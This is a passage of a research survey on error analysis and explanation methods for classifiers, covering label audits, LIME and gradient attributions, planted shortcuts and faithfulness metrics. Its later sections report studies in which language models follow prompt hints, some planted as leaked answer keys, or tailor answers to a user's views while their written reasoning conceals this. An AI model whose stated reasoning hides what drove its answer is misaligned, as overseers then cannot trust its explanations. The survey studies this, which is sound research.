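In many error analyses, researchers only read some of the errors and sort them by apparent cause. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, found that ten papers that did this sampled 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. The categories can also be vague. When the researchers asked several experts to find the errors covered by the same published description of an error type, the experts selected between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors.

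### Checking the labels

Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, show how much the second step can matter. Each sentence in the TACRED dataset has two marked names or phrases, and the model decides which of 41 relations, if any, connects them. Crowd workers chose the original labels. Alt and colleagues ran 49 models on the test set and selected the 1,923 sentences that at least half of the models got wrong, plus 427 that at least 39 models got right. Trained linguists then relabelled both groups without knowing whether each suggested label came from the crowd or from the models.

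The linguists changed 49.9% of the labels in the difficult group and 8.9% in the easy one. In one sentence, a man was arrested at Havana airport, and the crowd label said that he lived in Havana. With the revised labels, the models' average F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1. (F1 here is a score out of 100 that combines how many of the relations a model reports are right with how many of the real ones it finds.)

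That gain probably overstates how much bad labels had lowered the scores. The linguists mostly rechecked sentences on which the models had failed, so a correction could turn a failure into a success much more often than the reverse. Some of the about 13,000 test sentences they didn't check must have wrong labels that the models happened to match, and correcting those would lower the scores.

### Errors on posts that divided the annotators

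TACRED has detailed guidelines, so the linguists could usually establish which label was right. That is harder for hate speech. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained BERT, an older language model, on the majority labels in HateXplain. The model matched the majority label on 80.1% of the test posts where all three annotators agreed, but on only 57.9% of the 950 where they disagreed.

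Because HateXplain leaves out posts with three different labels, all 950 had split 2–1. A randomly chosen annotator from the panel matches the majority label on such a post 67% of the time. This figure overstates human accuracy, because the annotator's own vote helped decide the majority. The model's 42% error rate on these posts is therefore comparable to a human rate of at least 33%.

On 29.1% of the disputed posts, the model chose the dissenting annotator's label. On another 13%, it chose the label that nobody had picked. These figures imply that the model made about 590 errors in the whole test set, and that in about 280 of them it agreed with one of the three annotators. Those 280 count as errors only because the other two annotators disagreed. The unanimous posts, and the disputed posts where the model chose the label nobody had picked, are a better place to start looking for faults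 in the model.

Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise that 405 of the disputed posts (42.6%) were split between hate speech and offensive, with no vote for normal, which they describe as a concentration of disagreement at the boundary between the two classes. The concentration is fairly mild. The majority chose normal on 278 of the disputed posts, which therefore could not belong to this group. If the dissenters on the other 672 had picked at random between the two remaining labels, 35% of disputed posts would still have been split this way. The model also did no worse at this boundary (59.5%) than on disputed posts in general.

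Muhumuza and colleagues argue that annotators at the boundary understood the posts in the same way but had different thresholds for hate speech. They base this on the words annotators highlighted, which overlapped by an average of 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. This is good evidence against misreading only if the highlights justified each annotator's own vote. Mathew and colleagues partly describe them as justifying the majority label, and people defending the same label will tend to highlight the same words however they voted. In the abstract they submitted to the conference, Muhumuza and colleagues state as fact that the annotators "hold different values about where hate begins", but in the paper they say only that the pattern is consistent with different thresholds.

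Two remedies did not raise accuracy on the disputed posts. A model trained on soft labels scored 57.7%, and one that learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately and averaged the predictions scored 54.5%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution has to come from how the data is annotated. However, they measured accuracy against the majority label, which they consider unreliable on these posts. Their confidence figures are more informative. When the original model was wrong about a boundary post, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71. The other two models averaged 0.65 and 0.50 when they were wrong, and this lower confidence is more appropriate for posts on which people disagree.

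### How LIME scores words

For the third step, many developers use LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME deletes random words from many copies of a text, often thousands, and looks for word scores that add up, as nearly as possible, to the probability of the class in question for each copy. More precisely, it chooses the scores $w_i$ that minimise

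$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is still in copy $z$ and 0 if not, $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for that copy, and $w_0$ is a baseline. The factor $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original, so they count for more. To keep the explanation readable, LIME also limits how many words can have a score.

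Suppose that only two words in the river post matter to a classifier:

| Words left in the post | Probability of hate speech |
|---|---|
| "river" and "steal" | 0.90 |
| "river" only | 0.45 |
| "steal" only | 0.64 |
| Neither | 0.27 |

Deleting "steal" lowers the probability by 0.45 if "river" is present and by 0.37 if it isn't. If the four copies count equally, the score for "steal" is the average, 0.41, and the same calculation gives 0.22 for "river". The scores fit well here, because $g$ is within 0.02 of the true probability for every copy.

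They fit much less well if the words matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 when both words are present and 0.10 otherwise. Each word then gets a score of 0.40, which suggests a large effect on its own, but neither word has any effect without the other. The fitted sum is now off by 0.20 for every copy. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some models are too complex for a simple sum to fit, even close to a single text, and suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user.

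The copies are also not normal sentences. A classifier has probably never seen anything like "People across river would the coins off dead", so its response to such a fragment may be poor evidence of how it handled the full post. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces the fragments with fluent rewrites by a language model. These are more natural, but each one may have to change several words at once, which makes it harder to tell which word affected the prediction.

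### Right and wrong labels, familiar and strange reasons

The fourth step sorts texts into four groups, depending on whether the model's prediction was right and whether its explanation resembles the human rationale. In the examples below, we assume that annotators highlighted "People from across the river" and "steal" in the river post, and that hate speech is the correct label.

| | Explanation close to the rationale | Explanation far from the rationale |
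|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | "Hate speech", with high scores for "river" and "steal". There is no sign of a shortcut, but the model may still combine the words in a bad way. | "Hate speech", with high scores for the exclamation marks. The model may rely on a shortcut that will fail on other posts. |
| Prediction wrong | "Offensive", with high scores for "river" and "steal". The model may draw the line between the classes differently, or not connect the accusation with the group. | "Normal", with high scores for "coins" and "eyes". The model may have missed the accusation, or the attribution may be poor. |

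Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post that it classified correctly, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. These counts are evidence, independent of LIME, of a shortcut that would not work outside this collection. The classifier's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

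Mathew and colleagues give the example of a HateXplain post whose writer denies the Holocaust and then regrets that Hitler didn't finish it. BERT wrongly labelled the post offensive instead of hate speech, even though LIME gave high scores to several of the words that annotators had marked.

A low overlap can also be misleading. If annotators highlight six words of the river post and the attribution picks out only one of them, "steal", the overlap is 1/6. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds two measures: the share of the model's words that people marked, which is 1 in this example, and the share of people's words that the model used, which is 1/6. It defines eight patterns by combining the measures with whether the prediction was right. For instance, when a model uses only part of what people marked, the pattern is a "sufficient subset" if the prediction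 was right and an "insufficient subset" if it was wrong. But the measures alone don't show whether the words were sufficient. A model that labelled the river post normal based on "steal" may have needed more of the highlighted words, or it may have learned that "steal" is common in harmless posts about sport.

### What comparisons have found

The best-known comparison for hate speech dates from 2020 and is now mainly of historical interest. Mathew and colleagues trained several models with and without the annotators' highlights, then compared each model's five highest-scoring words with the words the annotators had highlighted. They scored the words in two ways, using the model's attention and LIME. In the table, "match" is an F1 score from 0 to 1. The BiRNN is an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word in both directions.

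| Model | Trained on highlights? | Accuracy | Match, attention | Match, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | No | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.386 |
| BiRNN | Yes | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.407 |
| BERT | No | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.468 |
| BERT | Yes | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.452 |

The most accurate model did not match people's highlights best, and Mathew and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. But which model comes closest to people depends on the attribution method. Of the two models trained on highlights, the BiRNN scores higher with attention and BERT scores higher with LIME. The BiRNN's high attention score is unsurprising, since training had adjusted its attention to fit the highlights. Mathew and colleagues report one average per model and do not separate right predictions from wrong ones, so readers can't tell from the table whether an error is more likely when a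 model's explanation differs from people's highlights.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, first posted in 2024 and since extended to newer models, compares human highlights with language models' self-explanations. Four small open models classified texts and then quoted the words that supported their answer. Their agreement with human highlights (kappa) was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews. It was only 0.12 to 0.24 for claims about climate change, but the human annotators' agreement with each other on those claims was just 0.36.

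The third task was to find signs of forced labour in news articles. Agreement between model and human reasons ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime and from 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability. The researchers point out that articles about overtime contain obvious keywords such as "hours", whereas abuse of vulnerability has no such keywords. High agreement may therefore reflect easily identified words in the text rather than human-like reasoning by the model.

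The researchers compared highlights only for texts that the models had classified correctly, so the results don't cover errors. Extending the comparison to misclassified texts would be simple, and would show whether the models quote different words from the human annotators or quote the same words but assign the wrong label.

The same study also computed attributions, which often gave the highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the input, instead of to words in the article. With this method, nearly every prediction would look far from the human rationale. Before treating a strange explanation as a sign of a shortcut, researchers should check how strange the explanations are for predictions they have no reason to doubt.

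### Patterns across a whole dataset

LIME explains one prediction at a time, so a developer with thousands of errors can't read every explanation. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) describes PREMISE, a program that searches for combinations of words that are more common in either a model's errors or its correct predictions. It needs only the texts and a record of which predictions were right. A pattern can include alternatives, such as "what" together with "color", "colors" or "colour".

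To keep the list of patterns short, PREMISE treats the search as a data compression problem. Suppose a pattern occurs in four of ten texts. Stating which four takes $\log_2 \binom{10}{4}$, or about 7.7 bits. If the model misclassified five of the texts, and all four occurrences are among them, stating which four of the five takes only $\log_2 \binom{5}{4}$, or 2.3 bits. Knowing which predictions were wrong saves 5.4 bits. If two occurrences were in misclassified texts and two in correctly classified ones, the saving would be only 1.1 bits. Adding a pattern to the list also takes bits, so PREMISE keeps a pattern only if it saves more bits than it adds.

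Hedderich and colleagues tried this on a program for recognising names, which had scored 0.93 (F1) on news texts like those in its training data but only 0.61 on a more varied collection. Some of the error patterns revealed problems with the reference labels. One pattern consisted of "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel". The collection contained Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names, so the program was marked wrong for finding them. Other patterns, such as "Wall Street", showed that the two collections had different rules about what counts as a name.

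They then trained the program further on five sentences for each of the top 50 patterns, and its score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 when they chose the extra sentences at random. The patterns were evidently useful for finding training material, but the words in them may not have caused the errors, because sentences that share a pattern may also share a source and a set of labelling rules.

In *Accountable Error Characterization*, Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021) trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and applied it to tweets about airlines, where its accuracy was 60%. They then trained a second classifier to predict the first one's errors from features such as question words, emotional words and mentions of time. Of the 50 tweets it rated most likely to be errors, 38 were, compared with 37 of the 50 tweets that the first classifier labelled with the least confidence. The features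 may still help explain the errors. For example, the first classifier labelled a clear complaint about being "on hold for 90 minutes" as neutral. Mentions of time may go with errors because waiting is a common complaint about airlines and a rare one about films.

Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, had a program learn rules that predict when a model will wrongly answer questions about pictures. One rule covered questions about where a piece of fruit is, which the model got wrong 80% of the time. But many of the answers counted as errors were reasonable. Asked where an apple was, the model had answered "table" when the reference answer was "on desk". Gao and colleagues traced the problem to the scoring, which required an exact match.

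Newer systems have a language model describe groups of errors in words, so they can capture causes that a list of vocabulary would miss. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts errors by the skill that the evaluated model seems to lack. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups similar failures, pairs those at the edge of each group with a similar question that the evaluated model got right, and asks a language model what distinguishes the failures. The pairs help because a description based on failures alone may fit the successes just as well. Because a fluent description can also be wrong, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) starts from types of question on which a model is known to fail often and checks whether such methods can find them.

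### From a suspected cause to a tested one

All these comparisons and patterns are correlations. Suppose LIME gives exclamation marks high scores in 60% of the posts that a classifier wrongly labels hate speech. If it also does so in 60% of the posts that the classifier labels correctly, the exclamation marks don't distinguish errors from successes. If it does so in only 10% of the correctly labeled posts, they do, but they may not cause the errors. Posts with exclamation marks may also contain more jokes, and the jokes may be the cause. LIME does test the effect of deleting words, but it averages that effect over copies of the post with many other words missing. Its scores also describe changes in the predicted probability, so the word with the highest score in a post can still make no difference to the label.

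Wu and colleagues show how comparing a model's errors with its successes can change a diagnosis. They studied BiDAF, a model that answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Asked who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*, it selected the man who had arranged the 1996 version. Several experts suspected that other names of the right kind often distracted the model, and 192 of its errors fitted this pattern. But BiDAF was right almost as often when the paragraph contained a possible distractor (79%) as it was across all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item (80%).

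Wu and colleagues take this to mean that distractors do little harm overall. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the 80% includes the questions with distractors. If nine in ten questions had one, BiDAF would have to answer 89% of the rest correctly to produce that average. Researchers should compare questions that have the suspected cause with questions that don't.

They also replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with a "#" in each of the 192 paragraphs. BiDAF then chose the right answer in 91 cases and a different wrong one in 56, and in 45 it still selected the same place in the text. They conclude that distractors caused many of these errors, even if the model usually answers correctly despite them. But the edit removes the model's first choice, and its second choice may be right whatever caused the original mistake. As a check, they could have replaced a name that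 the model had not selected.

Alt and colleagues found a similar result for TACRED. Sentences with an extra name of the same type as a marked name had about the average error rate, so they concluded that such names do not seem to harm performance. However, nearly 80% of TACRED's sentences contain no relation, and models rarely make mistakes on those. The average could easily hide an effect on the rest.

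Editing the sentences revealed more. Alt and colleagues compared two models on sentences that expressed a relation between two people or two organisations. SpanBERT scored 89.2 and KnowBERT 89.4. When they deleted everything except the two names and the words between them, SpanBERT fell to 58.2 but KnowBERT only to 83.8. Despite their similar scores on the full sentences, the models depended on very different parts of them. This is likely in part because KnowBERT was given the names, while SpanBERT was given only placeholders and had to rely on the context.

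An edit can also change the right answer. If the deleted words were the only evidence of a relation, "no relation" becomes correct, and a model that switches to it has not made an error. *TRUE* (2026) adds suspected causes of failure to reasoning problems that a model solved and removes them from problems that it failed, and it recalculates the right answer whenever an edit changes the problem. However, researchers cannot calculate the right label for an edited hateful post. If they replace "People from across the river" with the name of an ethnic group, they need new annotators to label the result before they can count the model's answer as an error.

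## Tests in which the cause of the prediction is known

Editing posts can show that exclamation marks make a classifier more likely to predict "hate speech", but only if someone thinks to check them. Researchers hope that explanations will suggest such causes. They can test this by planting a cause in the training data or the prompt, confirming that it controls the prediction, and checking whether the explanation identifies it.

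### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in three datasets: sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not toxic. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented words such as "#0" and "#1" at random positions, and changed the labels to fit a rule. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. They tried three rules, each in its own version of the data:

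- Single word: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Word in context: the same words determine the label, but only if another invented word is also present.
- Ordered pair: both words are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate shortcuts that models learn from real data. For example, classifiers trained on film reviews rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. A "3" indicates a rating only in combination with the words around it.

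Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, models trained on the modified data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, no better than chance. On ordinary texts, the shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so normal testing would not have revealed them.

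The check is incomplete for the word in context. Every test text contained both words that the rule requires, so a model that looked only for "#0" or "#1" would also have scored 100%. The training data discouraged this because it included texts with only one of the two words and an unchanged label. Testing the models on such texts would have shown whether they required both words.

### Which methods found the shortcut

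The researchers compared LIME with three kinds of attribution that use gradients. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and each number has its own gradient, so an analyst has to combine the gradients into one score per word. One way is to take the length of the gradient vector (the square root of the sum of squares), and another is to take the mean. For a word with gradients of 3 and −3, the length is about 4.2 but the mean is 0. "Gradient times input" multiplies each gradient by its number and adds up the results. "Integrated gradients" does something similar, but averages the gradients over many small steps from a blank text to the real one.

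The table gives results for whole film reviews. Each score is the share of the shortcut's words that the method ranked first (for the single-word rule) or in the top two (for the other rules). The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single word | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
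| Gradient, length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Gradient length was the best method for BERT, scoring at least 0.87 for every dataset and rule. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the words in the two-word shortcuts. A method's score on one-word shortcuts also did not reliably predict its score on two-word shortcuts. On the same LSTM and reviews, gradient times input scored 1.00 with one word but 0.35 with two.

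An analyst who finds only one part of a shortcut can be misled. For the LSTM on toxic comments, an analyst who ranked words by gradient length would have had to read 26 words down the ranking, on average, to find both parts of a word-in-context shortcut. An analyst who stopped at "#0" would think that this word alone determined the label.

Small choices in setting up a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Scoring each word by the mean of its gradient vector, instead of the vector's length, made gradients nearly useless for BERT. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which had used the mean, found single-word shortcuts in film-review sentences only 12% to 13% of the time.

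These results come from one training run per model, and developers would now choose neither kind of model for a difficult task. The planted words were also unusually easy targets, because they predicted the label perfectly and had no other meaning. An exclamation mark that is merely more common in hateful posts would be one clue among many. Bastings and colleagues mention that Idahl and colleagues also argued for tests on synthetic data in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) but reported no experiments. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes a newer method that first identifies the parts of a model's attention that affect the label and then traces their output back to individual words.

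### Different methods, same prediction

Unless the cause of a prediction has been planted, an analyst can't tell which attribution to believe. Bastings and colleagues applied four methods to one BERT prediction of the sentiment of a film-review sentence containing "eastwood". Gradient length gave that word the highest score in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good or bad reviews would have found support for the suspicion in one method and evidence against it in another.

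Some of this disagreement may be only apparent. Gradient length is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a word but not in which direction. The other methods give negative scores to words that count against the predicted label. A word that strongly opposes the prediction could rank first by gradient length and last by another method, and both rankings would be correct. This difference can't explain the middling score from integrated gradients.

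An analyst who uses only one method won't see where methods disagree. Using several and trusting the majority isn't safe either, because some methods are closely related. On BERT, gradient times input and one version of integrated gradients had identical scores for all nine combinations of dataset and rule, ranging from 0.29 to 0.59, so agreement between those two would add almost no evidence. It would be better to plant a shortcut of the suspected kind in one's own data, train the same kind of model on it, and choose the method that finds the shortcut.

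### Measuring faithfulness by deleting words

Planting a shortcut means training a new model. A cheaper test deletes words from the text and records how the existing model's probability changes. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, popularised two measures of this kind. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its predicted label for text $x$, and $r$ is the set of words that the explanation marks as important, then

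$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the marked words, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the marked words, so a low value is good. Eilertsen and colleagues' attention-trained model had mixed results on these two measures.

The classifier from the LIME example gave the full river post a probability of 0.90, and only the words "river" and "steal" affected its output.

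| Words marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "steal" | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.90 − 0.64 = 0.26 |
| "river" | 0.90 − 0.64 = 0.26 | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 |
| Both | 0.90 − 0.27 = 0.63 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 |

"Steal" is the better one-word explanation on both measures, and marking both words is better still. But marking the entire post would also give a perfect sufficiency of 0, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar length.

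The measures can also conflict. Suppose a different classifier gives 0.90 if either word is present and 0.10 if neither is. Marking "steal" then gives a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result in this example, because the probability stays at 0.90 when "steal" is removed and "river" remains.

A more serious objection, which also applies to LIME, is that the probability may fall because the shortened text is unlike anything in the training data, not because the missing words mattered. Bastings and colleagues' results for LIME suggest that this is a practical problem. LIME found 88% of the words in context in BERT's film-review sentences when they replaced words with a placeholder for unknown words, but 62% when they used BERT's mask symbol. Deleting the words gave worse results, on average, than either replacement. They suspect that the mask symbol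 did worse because, unlike the placeholder, it did not appear in the data used to train BERT on the task.

Developers can reduce the problem by including texts with missing words in the training data. If a model is already in use, they can at least repeat the test with several ways of removing words and check whether the ranking of explanations stays the same.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

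Every text in Bastings and colleagues' test contained the shortcut. An analyst who doesn't know what to look for may never examine such a text. If a shortcut occurs in 1% of posts, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 100 posts contains no examples of it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with images. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some versions, the training images of one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on that feature if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

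When an image contained a visible tag, attributions highlighted it for networks that relied on it, but often for normal networks too. The researchers scored how closely each attribution resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. For the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. Integrated gradients separated the two better for hand X-rays, scoring 0.67 when the network relied on the tag and 0.46 when it didn't. The methods mostly failed to reveal reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

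Bastings and colleagues scored attributions only on models that had learned a shortcut, so their results can't show how often text attributions flag a shortcut the model hasn't learned. An analyst who sees high scores for exclamation marks should remove the marks and check whether the predictions change before concluding that the model relies on them.

Adebayo and colleagues took images without the tag and compared attributions from networks that relied on it with attributions from normal networks. They concluded that the methods gave no reliable warning. But three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, roughly what the researchers call weak similarity, so the attributions did differ. Still, an analyst usually has one network and no normal one to compare it with, and a difference on untagged images wouldn't reveal that a tag was the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores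 (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

### Hints in the prompt

When language models explain their answers in words, researchers can put a known cause in the prompt instead of training it into the model. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding misleading features, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

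In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied a similar test to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of several hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If the answer changed to the hinted one, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and had other language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged this. He used two judging procedures:

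| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert supposedly believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in an answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
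| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two procedures differ most, by 43 points, on the hint that gives an expert's opinion. The keyword search accepted any reasoning that mentioned the professor's belief, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then gives a different argument for the same answer would pass the keyword search, but Claude could reject it.

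Claude judged that individual models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of parameters a model uses explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's paper. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that the judges used different criteria. Because the rate depends so much on the set-up, no single figure can describe how often models acknowledge what influenced them.

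Some of the answers counted as influenced may also have been coincidences. A model that was unsure of a question could have switched to the hinted answer for another reason, and then it would have been right to leave the hint out of its reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter design, with open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. A model is much less likely to arrive at a particular wrong answer by chance when it has no options to choose from.

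Users who see only the final answer learn less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hints, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. He reads this as a sign that models suppress the information. However, the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so brief answers without reasons are to be expected.

Hints are probably easy to leave out of an explanation because a model can follow one without any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning text tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. A model seldom needs reasoning text to label a short post or a pair of sentences correctly.

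### Less obvious hints

The hints in these tests are blunt. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) instead gave models information about a user's views. In one scenario, the question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was either a summary of the user's politics or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a search or other tool.

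All 15 models tested sometimes gave answers that matched the user's views. In those cases, the reasoning was less likely to include an explicit decision to tailor the answer when the model had to infer the views or received them through a tool than when the user's message stated them. The rates for the user's message and the tool differed by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring became more common when the cues were in the user's message.

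Part of the effect may come from answers that the cue didn't influence. Each scenario had two sides, and the researchers cued both equally often, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would match it about half the time. The actual match rates were between 43% and 58%, and lowest for inferred views that came through a tool. The researchers limited this problem by counting only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue.

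### Training models to explain themselves

Models can learn to report the influence of hints much more often. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had one language model read another's reasoning and predict what that model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the model that had received the hint rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and the researchers trained it on successful rewrites. They also penalised reasoning that led to wrong predictions, including claims that a hint had mattered when it hadn't.

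They tried this on SNLI pairs with two possible labels, entailed or not entailed. Before training, the second model recognised only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the label. Afterwards it recognised 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The trained model could still follow the hint. In an example from a set of moral questions, its reasoning first supported "yes", then continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and its answer was "no".

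The improvement did not extend far beyond such hints. In a separate experiment, Hase and Potts replaced the hints with related questions, such as the original question with "most" changed to "least", and trained the model to give reasoning that would help predict its answers to them. This raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. Training on hints that an answer was wrong, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect, also had little effect. It raised the score on a 100-point measure combining hits and false alarms from 53 to 57, while training on hints in favour of an answer raised it from 34 to 72.

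In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026; first posted November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues asked a model to report more directly on what affects its outputs. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and also recorded its answers without the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. In a related task, they altered the model's internal values while it completed a factual sentence and trained the copy to predict the effect on the output.

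| Who predicts Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of altering internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were right in every detail. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half of them.

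Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's advantage over Llama as privileged access, the ability of a model to use information about its own workings that an outsider lacks. In the task with hints, the advantage may have a simpler explanation. Qwen can estimate what it would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, while Llama would have to predict which questions Qwen gets wrong, and how. The smaller advantage in the other task is harder to explain this way.

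### Confirming a cause and discovering one

In all these experiments the researchers knew the cause in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) started from behaviour that nobody had planted. Language models responded to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and another model picked out unexpected responses and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model changed only the names of the function's parameters, from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

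Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that describe a model's internal activity would help another language model predict the results of such edits. With each of the three tools, the second model predicted no better than it did from the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions included the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed.

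Training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour worked better, and the skill carried over to predicting the effects of inserted hints. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so this study found no sign of privileged access. Open-ended explanations from models trained to give them helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

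Proposing a cause may be easier than identifying the right one. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested why a model behaved strangely, and gave older versions of Claude only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. People had already found these causes, so the sample may leave out harder ones. Still, an explanation that offers one more plausible cause adds little if a language model can list ten, because the analyst needs to know which one is right.

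The evidence therefore supports using explanations to check a suspected cause if the method has found planted causes of the same kind in a similar model and editing the text confirms the result. Evidence that explanations reveal unsuspected causes is much weaker. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that each hint test is tied to a particular task or shortcut, so passing one is little evidence that a method can find causes nobody thought to plant.

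Researchers can also discover what influences a model's decisions without trusting any explanation. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models propose many features that might sway decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program then tested which features made a statistically significant difference, and used the deciding model's stated reasons only to identify those the model hadn't mentioned. Besides known biases such as gender and race, the program found effects of Spanish fluency and of how formally an applicant wrote.

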